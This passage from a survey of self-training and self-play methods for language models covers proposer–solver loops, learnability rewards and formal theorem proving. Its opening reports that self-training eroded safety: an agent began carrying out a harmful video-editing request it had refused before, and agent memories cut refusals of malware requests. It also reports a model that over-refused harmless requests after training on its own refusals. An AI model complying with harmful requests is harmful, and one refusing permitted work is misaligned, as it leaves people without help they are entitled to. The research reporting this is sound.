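None of the four models in the table was very safe to begin with, and the two coder models refused only about a third of the requests for malware, so they are a limited guide to models with thorough safety training. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is larger and had been trained to follow instructions, also became less safe after training on tasks from model-generated environments. So did SEAgent, a seven-billion-parameter agent that learns to operate a computer. Its rate of unsafe task completion rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on a set of 140 cases. This was partly because it had become much better at completing tasks in general, but it also carried out some harmful requests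 that it had refused before training. When a user asked it to hide a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten viewers, the trained agent started editing the video.

Agents can also become less safe without any change to their parameters. Shao and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B a memory of strategies from earlier programming tasks, and its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined in every tested model when agents reused experience from harmless tasks. The decline was smaller in models that were safer at the start, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results cover much stronger models, but they concern what an agent reads before it acts, so they don't show how training would affect the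 same models.

Small tests can also give false alarms. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, Xu and colleagues at first saw a 10-point drop in refusals after self-training, but the test had too few requests to show whether the refusal rate had changed.

Self-training can make a model refuse more often if the loop selects refusals. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3-8B trained on its own refusals of harmful political requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its average rate of unsafe responses on a broader set of tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on a test of harmless requests also rose, from 2% to 74%.

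## Letting the model set its own problems

When a fixed set of problems runs out, the model can keep the loop going by writing new problems as well as solving them. In this setup, the proposer (called the challenger in some papers) writes the problems and the solver attempts them, with the model playing both roles. The solver trains on its attempts as before. The proposer can train too, usually on a learnability reward, which it gets for problems that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. As the solver improves, it starts getting the old problems right every time, so the proposer has to write harder ones to get the reward.

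When a model makes up a problem, it has no answer key, and no rules settle the result as they do in chess. The loop therefore needs some way to find the right answer, and the main systems differ most in how they do this.

### Two roles from one model

The proposer and the solver usually start from the same base model. In the simplest arrangement, they share all their parameters, and the prompt determines which role the model plays. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement, so each update to one role also changes the other. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two copies of the base model separately. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the proposer's parameters frozen and adapts only the examples in its prompt to the solver's progress.

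### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero builds all its problems from Python programs. Each problem comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. For the list 1, 2, 3, it returns 12. This triplet can become three kinds of task:

- **Deduction.** The solver gets the program and the input, and predicts the output.
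- **Abduction.** The solver gets the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. A list containing only the number 6 also gives 12, so it counts as correct.
- **Induction.** The solver gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. It sees only half of the pairs, and its program has to work on the others too.

The proposer can write a problem without first working out its answer. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description for it. The loop discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. The interpreter runs the code again to check the solver's answers.

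Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For each new deduction or abduction problem, the prompt includes a few of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer, -0.5 for a wrong one, and -1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds when it attempts the problem several times. If the success rate is p, the proposer's reward is 1 - p, except that it is 0 when p is 0 or 1. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve.

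One joint update then trains both roles. Typical scores differ across the six combinations of role and task type, so the loop adjusts scores within each combination, as GRPO does within each problem. It therefore compares a deduction attempt only with other deduction attempts.

These are the average scores before and after training, on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
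|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 35.0% → 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 40.2% → 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 40.1% → 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% | 16.0% → 19.2% |

Among the coder models, the larger ones gained more. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the models trained only on code tasks. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the 3B model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

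Absolute Zero's lead over training on human data came from a comparison between models with different starting points. The 7B coder model scored 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best earlier 7B model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems but started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B rather than the coder version. From the same general version, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for the model trained on curated problems and 46.7% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Curated data also did slightly better with Llama (20.5%).

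Starting from the coder version, Absolute Zero worked much better than training on 22,000 curated coding problems. Two models trained on that set averaged 42.4% and 44.3%, and their mathematics scores rose by about 4 points, compared with 15 for Absolute Zero. So the model's own problems can work as well as curated ones, but which work better depends on the starting model and the dataset.

Training the proposer accounted for a small part of the gain. The general 7B model improved from 39.8% to 45.4% when the loop trained only the solver role, and to 46.8% when it trained both. Showing the model its earlier problems mattered more, since it scored only 43.8% when a fixed prompt was used to generate new ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the two roles interfere with each other because they share parameters.

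### R-Zero

R-Zero sets mathematics questions in ordinary language, so no interpreter can work out the answers. It uses the solver's most common answer as a pseudo-label, as TTRL does, but the questions are the model's own. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays frozen. The solver answers each new question ten times, and p is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns 1 - 2|p - 1/2|, which is highest when half of the answers agree. A penalty reduces the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.
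2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The loop keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
3. The solver trains on the pseudo-labels for 15 steps with GRPO.

Huang and colleagues tested this on four models. Over three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.2% to 54.7% for Qwen3-8B. It rose by only 2 to 3 points for two models derived from Llama. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain came in the first round.

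In R-Zero, the 4B solver scored 48.1% after one round with a trained proposer, but only 44.4% when an untrained proposer wrote the questions. Training on R-Zero's questions also worked nearly as well as training on human-labelled ones. On five of the benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 56.2% before training, 65.3% after three rounds of R-Zero and 66.8% after training on a human-labelled set.

The improvement didn't last. The table shows the 4B model's results through a fourth round, both with the usual two copies and with a version in which both roles share one set of parameters.

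| Round | Two copies: mathematics score | Two copies: correct pseudo-labels | Shared: mathematics score | Shared: correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

As the questions got harder, the majority vote was wrong more often. Google's Gemini judged the two-copy labels in the table. GPT-4o judged a different sample and gave higher figures of 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds. Both judges can make mistakes, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

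Bad labels can't fully explain the decline. A 0.6B model started to get worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that a form of model collapse also contributes.

Using the same parameters to write questions and solve them hurt R-Zero from the first round. The team suspects that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also shares parameters but made large gains, probably because the interpreter supplies the answers, so overconfidence can't corrupt them.

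### The two learnability rewards compared

Suppose the solver attempts four different problems eight times each. The last column shows the solver's training signal, p(1 - p).

| Successes in 8 attempts | p | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward | p(1 - p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

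R-Zero's reward ranks the four problems in the same order as p(1 - p). Absolute Zero's reward is seven times as large for the problem with one success as for the one with seven, although both give the solver an equally strong signal. This preference can be justified if the solver is improving, because the harder problem will become more useful before it becomes too easy, while the easier one will soon be too easy to provide much signal.

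Absolute Zero rewards the proposer more for harder problems, but gives it nothing if the solver fails every attempt, which often happens when a problem is very hard. If the solver's true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is (1 - p) - (1 - p)^8. This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with problems the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

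Huang and colleagues justify their reward by showing theoretically that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least p(1 - p)/(2β²), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This lower bound is highest at p = 0.5, but the actual distance may be larger, so the solver could still learn more from harder problems.

The two methods also measure success differently. Suppose four of the eight answers to a question are the same wrong number, and the other four are wrong in different ways. R-Zero gives the full reward because 50% of the answers agree, while Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward because its interpreter marks all eight wrong.

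### Propose, Solve, Verify

An interpreter can check an answer about a given program, but it can't show that a new program works on every possible input, as formal verification can. In Propose, Solve, Verify, the proposer writes specifications for programs in the language Rust. A specification sets out which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. For a sorting program, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. The solver writes the program and any extra proof steps. A tool called Verus accepts the program only if it can prove that the program always meets the specification.

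Verus sometimes fails to prove a correct program correct, so Wilf and colleagues train only on accepted programs and don't penalise rejected ones. The loop starts from specifications derived from human-written problems, but the model never trains on human-written solutions in the loop.

In each round, the solver makes ten attempts at every specification. The loop labels a specification easy if at least 80% of the attempts succeed, medium if 20% up to 80% succeed, hard if fewer than 20% succeed, and impossible if none succeed. The proposer's prompt contains three examples of each difficulty and the target difficulty for the new specification. The loop then fine-tunes the original solver, a 3B Qwen2.5 coder model, on one accepted program per specification.

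Wilf and colleagues compared this method with the same kind of training on the starting problems alone. Both loops started from 274 specifications. On a separate benchmark called MBPP, 25.3% of single attempts succeeded with new problems, compared with 11.0% without them. On the 274 starting specifications, new problems raised single-attempt success from 34.5% to 65.6% and pass@10 from 63.4% to 80.1%.

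Writing more problems helped throughout the tested range. Increasing the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised single-attempt success on the starting set from 59.5% to 74.3%. Spreading the same number of problems over more rounds also helped. With 1,000 new specifications in total, one round gave 21.0% and five rounds gave 42.3%. Some of that difference may come from extra practice, since the solver retries all earlier specifications in each round.

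The team then removed parts of the method one at a time and averaged nine scores from three benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.3% |
| No difficulty labels in the prompt | 40.9% |
| The same examples in every prompt | 38.7% |
| Training on all programs, accepted or not | 27.9% |

Verification mattered most by a wide margin. Refreshing the examples mattered more than the difficulty labels, and it produced about two and a half times as many different specifications. The labels gave the proposer only loose control over difficulty. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at problems meant to be hard.

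### Tasks without an exact check

When a request is open-ended, such as to write advice or a story, neither an interpreter nor a majority vote can supply the right answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses an outside reward model, a network trained to score responses. A 3B Llama model acts as both proposer and solver. The solver's reward is the score and the proposer's is the negative of that score, so the proposer gains from requests that the solver handles badly. After 1,000 steps, one of the proposer's requests was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

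This contest sometimes degenerated, and with one reward model the solver began to answer most requests in Python code. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score from a frozen copy of the starting model to both rewards. The final model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, while a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. Ties count separately, so an unchanged model would win about a third of the time.

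A fixed reward model limits further gains once the solver's responses are too good for it to rank. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, try to raise this limit by training the judge along with the proposer and solver. The judge learns from pairs of responses rather than from its own scores. In each pair, one response should be better because of how the loop produced it. In some pairs, the solver's response should beat the proposer's response to the same problem. In others, a response assembled from the solutions to smaller subproblems should beat the solver's direct attempt.

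The second assumption was wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside check, preferred the assembled response in only 21% of comparisons in the first round, but in 70% to 80% later. It preferred the solver's response to the proposer's in 88% of comparisons at first and about 66% later, so one kind of pair became more reliable as the other became less reliable.

When the judge was updated during training, a 4B Qwen3 model's average score on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds. With a frozen judge, progress stopped after about three rounds and the score ended at 16.4. The paper's title includes the phrase "from Zero Data", but the judge began as a reward model that another team had already trained, so the result shows that the loop can improve an existing judge, not that it can create one from nothing.

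Problems can also come from documents. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer draws its questions from a collection of texts and adjusts their difficulty based on the solver's results, so new subject matter can keep entering the loop. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) list an average of 50.2% over nine reasoning benchmarks for a 4B Qwen3 model trained this way, citing an earlier paper. R-Zero reached 47.9% in their own run. With the 8B model, the two methods scored 53.9% and 53.8%, so the advantage of using documents is uncertain.

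A proposer can also prepare a model for one particular problem. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hard programming problem and no way to check solutions to it. The proposer writes related practice problems, each built around a reference program whose output provides the answers for the tests. For a target problem about finding the largest common divisor of groups of numbers, one practice problem was to count how many numbers in a list each divisor divides.

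Yoshiyama and colleagues use R-Zero's reward for their proposer, but p is the share of attempts that pass the tests rather than the share that agree. Both roles use the same frozen 8B model, each with its own small set of trainable parameters, because sharing one set had led to conflicting updates. Training this way raised average accuracy by 35 percentage points on hard problems that the base model solved less than 70% of the time. But there was practically no gain on problems that the base model solved in 10% or fewer of its attempts. They conclude that the method makes a model more consistent at solving problems it can already sometimes solve.

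### What a moderate success rate leaves out

A problem can have an ideal success rate and still teach nothing useful. Suppose the question is whether the thousandth decimal digit of some square root is even. A model that cannot work this out will guess and be right about half the time. In Absolute Zero, such a problem would earn the proposer an average reward of about 0.5. In R-Zero, the average reward would be about 0.75, and the problem would have an 89% chance of passing the filter, which accepts three to seven correct answers out of ten. The solver would then train on its lucky guesses, and the most it could learn is the answer to that one question.

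The submarine request shows a related weakness of rewards with no lower limit on success. A request can be difficult because it is impossible, in which case a low score is little help in identifying what the solver needs to practise. Formal verification doesn't solve this problem either. If a specification requires only that the output list is sorted, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Verus would correctly accept the program, but the solver would learn nothing about sorting.

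Sound, moderately difficult problems can also be repetitive. Wei and colleagues point out that many different questions can expose the same weakness, and that a proposer can lengthen its questions with story details that add no new reasoning. R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing wording, so it would not penalize two questions that test the same skill in different words.

DiagEvo records why the solver fails. A second model compares a failed attempt with one that matched the majority answer and describes the first important difference in the reasoning. The proposer then writes new questions aimed at the most frequent causes of error, until the solver's answers to them mostly agree. With a 4B Qwen3 solver, DiagEvo averaged 53.5% across nine benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for R-Zero. Some of this gain may come from the second model, which had already been instruction-tuned and so brought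 in outside knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues define the learnability reward in principle as the improvement expected from practising a problem. The success rate is a substitute that the loop can calculate from a handful of attempts. Measuring the improvement itself would require training a solver on the problem and then testing it on other problems that matter.

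## Setting problems that lead to ones the model cannot yet solve

When a model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, a chain of easier problems can supply the training signal that the problem itself does not. Suppose the problem needs six ideas, and the model finds each one independently in one attempt out of ten, so that it finds all six together in one attempt out of a million. On a problem that needs only one of the ideas, it succeeds one time in ten, so it can train on its successes until it finds that idea every time. It then succeeds one time in ten on a problem that needs that idea and one more, and the same is true of each later problem up to the target. Even if each of the six stages took 1,000 attempts, the total would be 6,000, compared with an average of a million for a first success on the target alone.

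This idealised calculation assumes that the ideas are independent, that practice carries over completely from each problem to the next, and that somebody knows which easier problems to set. Some hard problems may depend on a single idea that has no easier version.

An easier problem is a stepping stone if practising it makes a harder target solvable. A learnability reward doesn't single out such problems, so several methods start from targets the model fails and search for practice problems that would help the model solve them.

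### Rewarding the teacher for the student's progress

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) built a training loop called SOAR. It starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. One copy, the teacher, writes problems, and the other, the student, practises on them. SOAR rewards the teacher for problems that improve the student's results on the target problems.

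The targets were problems that the model had failed 128 times out of 128. A pool of 5,000 MATH problems contained 719 of these. Half of them served to measure the student's progress during the loop, and the other half were for the final test. Each round has four stages:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, which the loop divides into four sets of 64. Nothing checks the answers.
2. Four separate copies of the student train on each set for ten steps.
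3. The trained students attempt 64 of the hard problems. The set's reward is their average accuracy minus the student's accuracy before training.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write problems like those in the sets with the highest rewards. The student returns to its earlier state.

The teacher has no access to the hard problems. Its prompt is a request for a challenging problem, with a list of broad topics such as algebra and geometry, so the reward is the teacher's only information about the hard problems.

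That reward is small and noisy. One extra success on 64 problems adds about 1.6 percentage points, so the loop averages over several students. When the average reward over three rounds passes one percentage point, the loop promotes a student that trained on the best set. This student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher must then find problems that help a better student. No run had more than four promotions in up to 200 rounds. The sets that led to promotions contained 128 to 256 problems per run.

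Sundaram and colleagues tested these problems by training new students on them and the hard training problems together. They repeated the test on HARP, another collection of competition problems. The table shows pass@32 on the hard problems they had set aside, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% ± 1.3 | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% ± 2.6 | 8.2% ± 1.0 |
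| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts | 12.4% ± 7.4 | not tested |
| With problems from a teacher trained on a learnability reward | 14.1% ± 7.5 | 9.6% ± 2.1 |
| With SOAR's problems | 18.9% ± 5.3 | 12.3% ± 2.0 |
| With 128 real MATH problems | 21.8% ± 0.9 | 11.9% ± 0.9 |

The untrained model scores above zero because the final test used new attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has about a 53% chance of failing it 128 times in a row, so the targets were very hard but not all impossible.

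On MATH, SOAR's problems raised pass@32 by 9.3 points over training on the hard problems alone, while making four times as many attempts at the hard problems raised it by 2.8 points. Results varied so much between runs that the size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out most of the computation SOAR used. A SOAR run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, 16 to 20 times the computation for training one student. But training longer on the hard problems would not have helped, because test accuracy fell late in training.

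Real problems from MATH improved results on MATH slightly more than SOAR's problems did, and improved results on HARP about as much. SOAR's problems also helped on OlympiadBench, which had played no part in the teacher's reward. Adding the problems written for HARP raised pass@32 on the hard part of OlympiadBench from 6.9% to 12.0%.

### Useful problems with wrong answers

Most of SOAR's useful problems were flawed. Of the problems that had led to promotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 32.8% to have a fully correct answer and about 65% to be well posed. One problem asked for the value of x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x - 1) and gave the answer 2, although there is no equation to solve. The teacher trained on a learnability reward wrote correct answers 55.5% of the time, yet its problems helped less.

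It isn't obvious how a problem with a wrong answer can help, since the student gets the full reward only if it makes the same mistake as the teacher. Practice with the required format can't explain the difference, because students that trained only on the hard problems also got a small reward for any answer in that format.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure and content matter more than the correctness of its answer. But the third of the problems that had correct answers may have produced most of the gain. That third amounts to roughly 40 to 80 problems per run, and in a separate test on MATH, as few as 32 real problems helped at least as much as the same number from a SOAR teacher. Training some students on only the problems with correct answers and others on only those with incorrect answers would help to settle this.

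The learnability reward had a clearer effect on variety. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, was about 35 for 128 problems from the untrained teacher. It was 32 to 35 after SOAR's training, but only 11 after training with the learnability reward. One of the three teachers trained on that reward wrote problems that brought students little or no progress on any of the three collections, although others wrote very effective ones. This experiment counted an answer as right if it matched the teacher's unchecked answer, so the result may not carry over to a loop like Absolute Zero, in which an interpreter supplies the answers.

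In the best runs with the untrained teacher, students improved about as much as they did with SOAR's teacher, but the results were less reliable. SOAR therefore seems to have taught the teacher to write useful problems more often, rather than to write a new kind of problem.

The trained teacher was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems itself. Sundaram and colleagues take this as evidence that writing useful problems and solving hard ones are largely separate abilities. The teacher's failure to improve is not very surprising, since the loop never rewarded it for solving anything. It is more surprising that a model could write helpful practice for problems it had failed 128 times, since the practice in Yoshiyama and colleagues' experiments had hardly helped with the hardest targets.

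### Stepping stones among theorems

SOAR needs an answer key for its target problems. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can replace the answer key, and it can also check the practice problems. Most of this work uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step.

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a language model both to propose theorems and to prove them. The proposer starts from a theorem that the prover has already proved and writes a related one. It then trains on the proposed theorems that the prover could barely prove, so its proposals get harder as the prover improves. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of formal problems. The best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.1%, but other differences between the systems may account for part of the gap.

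In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) work out when such a process can keep going. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover under consideration succeeds on both at nearly the same rate. If success rates on linked theorems differ by at most 30 percentage points, a prover that succeeds 90% of the time on one theorem succeeds at least 60% of the time on its neighbours. It can train on its proofs of those neighbours until it masters them, and then move on to their neighbours.

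Their main result assumes that training generalises reliably to theorems like those in the training set, and that the network of theorems has no bottlenecks, meaning that for any finite group of theorems, at least a fixed share of the members' links lead outside the group. Under these assumptions, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At 10% growth per round, for example, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 rounds.

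The guarantee covers how many theorems the prover learns but not which ones. Chen and Li point out that the prover could keep adding more and more complicated arithmetic problems without ever reaching a particular target, especially one behind a bottleneck. They therefore propose a measure of variety, which counts all the theorems within a given number of links of those the prover knows. A prover whose six theorems are spread over two regions of the network has more new theorems within reach than one whose six are all in one region.

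In practice, too, a proposer can collapse, meaning it keeps earning its reward with problems that no longer help the solver. Dong and Ma had to filter out inelegant, needlessly complicated theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's proposals tended to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems were varied.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that most earlier experiments were too short to show this kind of collapse. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been trained extensively on Lean proofs. One copy is the solver, another is the proposer, and the third is a guide that scores the proposer's problems. The aim is to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 formal problems, which range from school to undergraduate level.

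In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every problem in the set. For each problem the solver has never solved, the proposer is given the problem and writes an easier theorem that should help with it. The solver also makes eight attempts at each of these theorems, and Lean checks all the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, except those for problems it solved in more than half of its attempts.

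The proposer's reward is the product of two scores:

reward = solve score × guide score

If the solver proves a share s of its eight attempts, the solve score is 1 - s. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in that round. The guide score is

relevance + (2 - complexity) + (1 - redundancy), or zero if the sum is negative.

In the guide score, relevance to the target ranges from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion ranges from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

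A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy gets a guide score of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, its solve score is 0.75, so the proposer earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 before the loop rescales the rewards. If the conclusion were convoluted, with a complexity of 3, the reward would be zero at any success rate. The formula penalizes irrelevance less, since a simple theorem unrelated to the target still gets a guide score of 3.

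### How far the guided loop went

Bailey and colleagues count a problem as solved once the solver has proved it at least once during training. To estimate where progress would end, they fitted a curve to the share of problems solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A - R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts so far, and R₀ is the starting share. A is the share the curve approaches in the long run, so it is an estimate of the capability ceiling. M marks the halfway point, and B controls how quickly the curve rises.

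For Self-Guided Self-Play, the estimated ceiling A was 67.1%, which was 7% higher than the estimate for the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that trained on the 3,323 problems alone. The loop passed that method's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so the advantage doesn't rest only on extrapolation. It also overtook STP on the same problems after about a million attempts.

Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 problems unsolved after four million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of those, although it took eight million attempts. The comparison somewhat favours Self-Guided Self-Play, because Bailey and colleagues chose problems that reinforcement learning had failed to solve, and a second run of reinforcement learning would probably have solved a few of them by luck.

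Some of the remaining problems may have no proof, because they come from a collection that software translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that over 80% of the unsolved problems in a sample from collections such as this one were faulty translations. Bailey and colleagues removed statements that a prover could disprove and others that GPT-5 mini judged impossible, but they probably missed some unprovable ones. Part of the estimated ceiling may therefore be due to the problem set rather than the method.

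After 200 rounds, the seven-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. By then, the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and had trained on its successes. The result shows how much long practice on a particular set of problems can achieve, but it doesn't show that the small model is a better prover in general.

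### What the guide prevented

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, over 80% of the proposer's theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% in the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. Adding alternatives is probably an easy way to make a theorem harder to prove without requiring new mathematics. The solver proved more of these theorems than of the guided ones, so it had more proofs to train on, but it solved fewer of the targets.

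The collapse became severe only after about four million attempts, and its effect on the ceiling was modest. The estimated ceiling without the guide was 65.5%, which is 1.6 points lower than with it, and the fitted values vary by about 1.1 points. The evidence that the guide kept the problems clean is much stronger than the evidence that it raised the ceiling.

Showing the proposer the target mattered more. Without targets or a guide, the proposer still wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Freezing the proposer gave a result in between. The solver gradually mastered everything the frozen proposer tended to write, leaving less and less useful practice.

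The solver also has to keep some variety in its proofs. When a training objective caused entropy collapse, the solver's success rates moved toward 0 and 1. This left the proposer with almost no reward, and self-play added practically nothing.

As the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the practice theorems for that target were suitable for training. This would happen if the practice theorems were useful stepping stones or if the solver were improving generally in that area of mathematics, so it doesn't show that the practice theorems led to the proof.

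The method needs more outside help than the name "self-guided" suggests. After a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems and revised the guide's prompt to penalise the flaws they saw. The final prompt penalises conclusions with many alternatives, so the proposer's avoidance of them is due in large part to human supervision. The base model also followed the guide's required format only 54.7% of the time, so they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini. The guide doesn't learn during the loop, and they expect the hardest targets to need one that does.

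### Practice from failed proofs and variants

A failed proof can contain an easier problem that leads to the original one. Suppose a prover has to show that n³ - n is always divisible by 6. It splits the task into divisibility by 2 and by 3, proves the first part and gets stuck on the second. Divisibility by 3 is then an easier theorem that would complete the proof. Lin and colleagues use a Lean command that extracts such unfinished parts automatically. Some extracted statements may be false because the attempt went wrong, so they add the negation of each one to the training set.

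Another model, Qwen3-32B, also writes problems in ordinary language. It writes easier versions or parts of problems the prover hasn't solved, and harder variants of problems the prover has solved. Other models translate these into Lean and discard any that seem trivial. If a statement seems false, its negation goes into the training set.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter prover solved 84.6% of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem, slightly more than the 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The 32-billion-parameter version of the new prover solved 88.1%, or 90.4% when it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. These were the best results for open models when the system came out in the summer of 2025.

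It is hard to tell how much the graded problems contributed, because the recipe also included reinforcement learning, training in self-correction and averaging the parameters of different models. It also relied on stronger models. The first training proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including the 671-billion-parameter version that the new provers later beat.

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cite, concentrates practice on a single target problem (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). It first runs an ordinary proof search. If that fails, a language model writes variants of the problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and the prover trains on them while it continues to attempt the target. At full scale, the language model writes millions of variants.

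This training raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over a search of 12 TPU-hours per problem (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), both on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems and on university-level problems from the Putnam competition. But it used up to hundreds of TPU-days per problem. Lengthening the search from two TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, had added just over 10 points. If that trend continued, a search of 200 TPU-days would add roughly another 10, so some of the 15 points may come only from the extra computation.

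Bailey and colleagues note that AlphaProof uses a frozen Gemini model to write its problem variants. In their own experiment, a frozen proposer did worse than one that trained along with the solver. AlphaProof might therefore also gain from training its variant writer, although Gemini is a much stronger model and may take longer to run out of useful variants.

### What each method needs from outside

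All five methods use some outside information, but they get it in different places.

| Method | Who writes the practice problems | What checks the solutions | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | A copy of the model that never sees the targets | An answer key for the targets; nothing for the practice problems | None during the loop |
| STP | The model, starting from theorems it has proved | A proof checker | Filters against inelegant theorems |
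| Self-Guided Self-Play | A copy of the model that sees the target | Lean | A hand-tuned prompt for the guide, format examples from GPT-4.1 mini, problem filtering by GPT-5 mini |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Lean, from failed proofs, and Qwen3-32B | Lean | Proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 50,000 translated problems from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| AlphaProof | A Gemini model that sees the target | Lean | About a million human problems for earlier training, 300,000 steps from human proofs |

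None of the five methods needs a worked solution to the target problem. SOAR needs the final answers to a few hundred hard problems, but its teacher learns about those problems only through the student's scores on them. Only SOAR's practice problems can come with wrong answers.

The other methods avoid wrong answers by working in a formal language, so they need to translate problems written in ordinary language. AlphaProof's developers turned their million human problems into about 80 million formal ones, many of which may not mean quite the same as the originals. This does little harm in training, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of any formal statement, so even a bad translation gives the prover something valid to work on. A bad translation of the target problem is more serious, because the prover may then spend all its effort on the wrong problem or on one with no solution.

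A loop can also run without human-written problems. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that starts with only axioms and rules of inference. It alternates between searching for proofs and picking out useful theorems, which it uses as building blocks in later searches. The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some problems from a human-written benchmark.

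## Whether the loop adds ability or only brings out what was there

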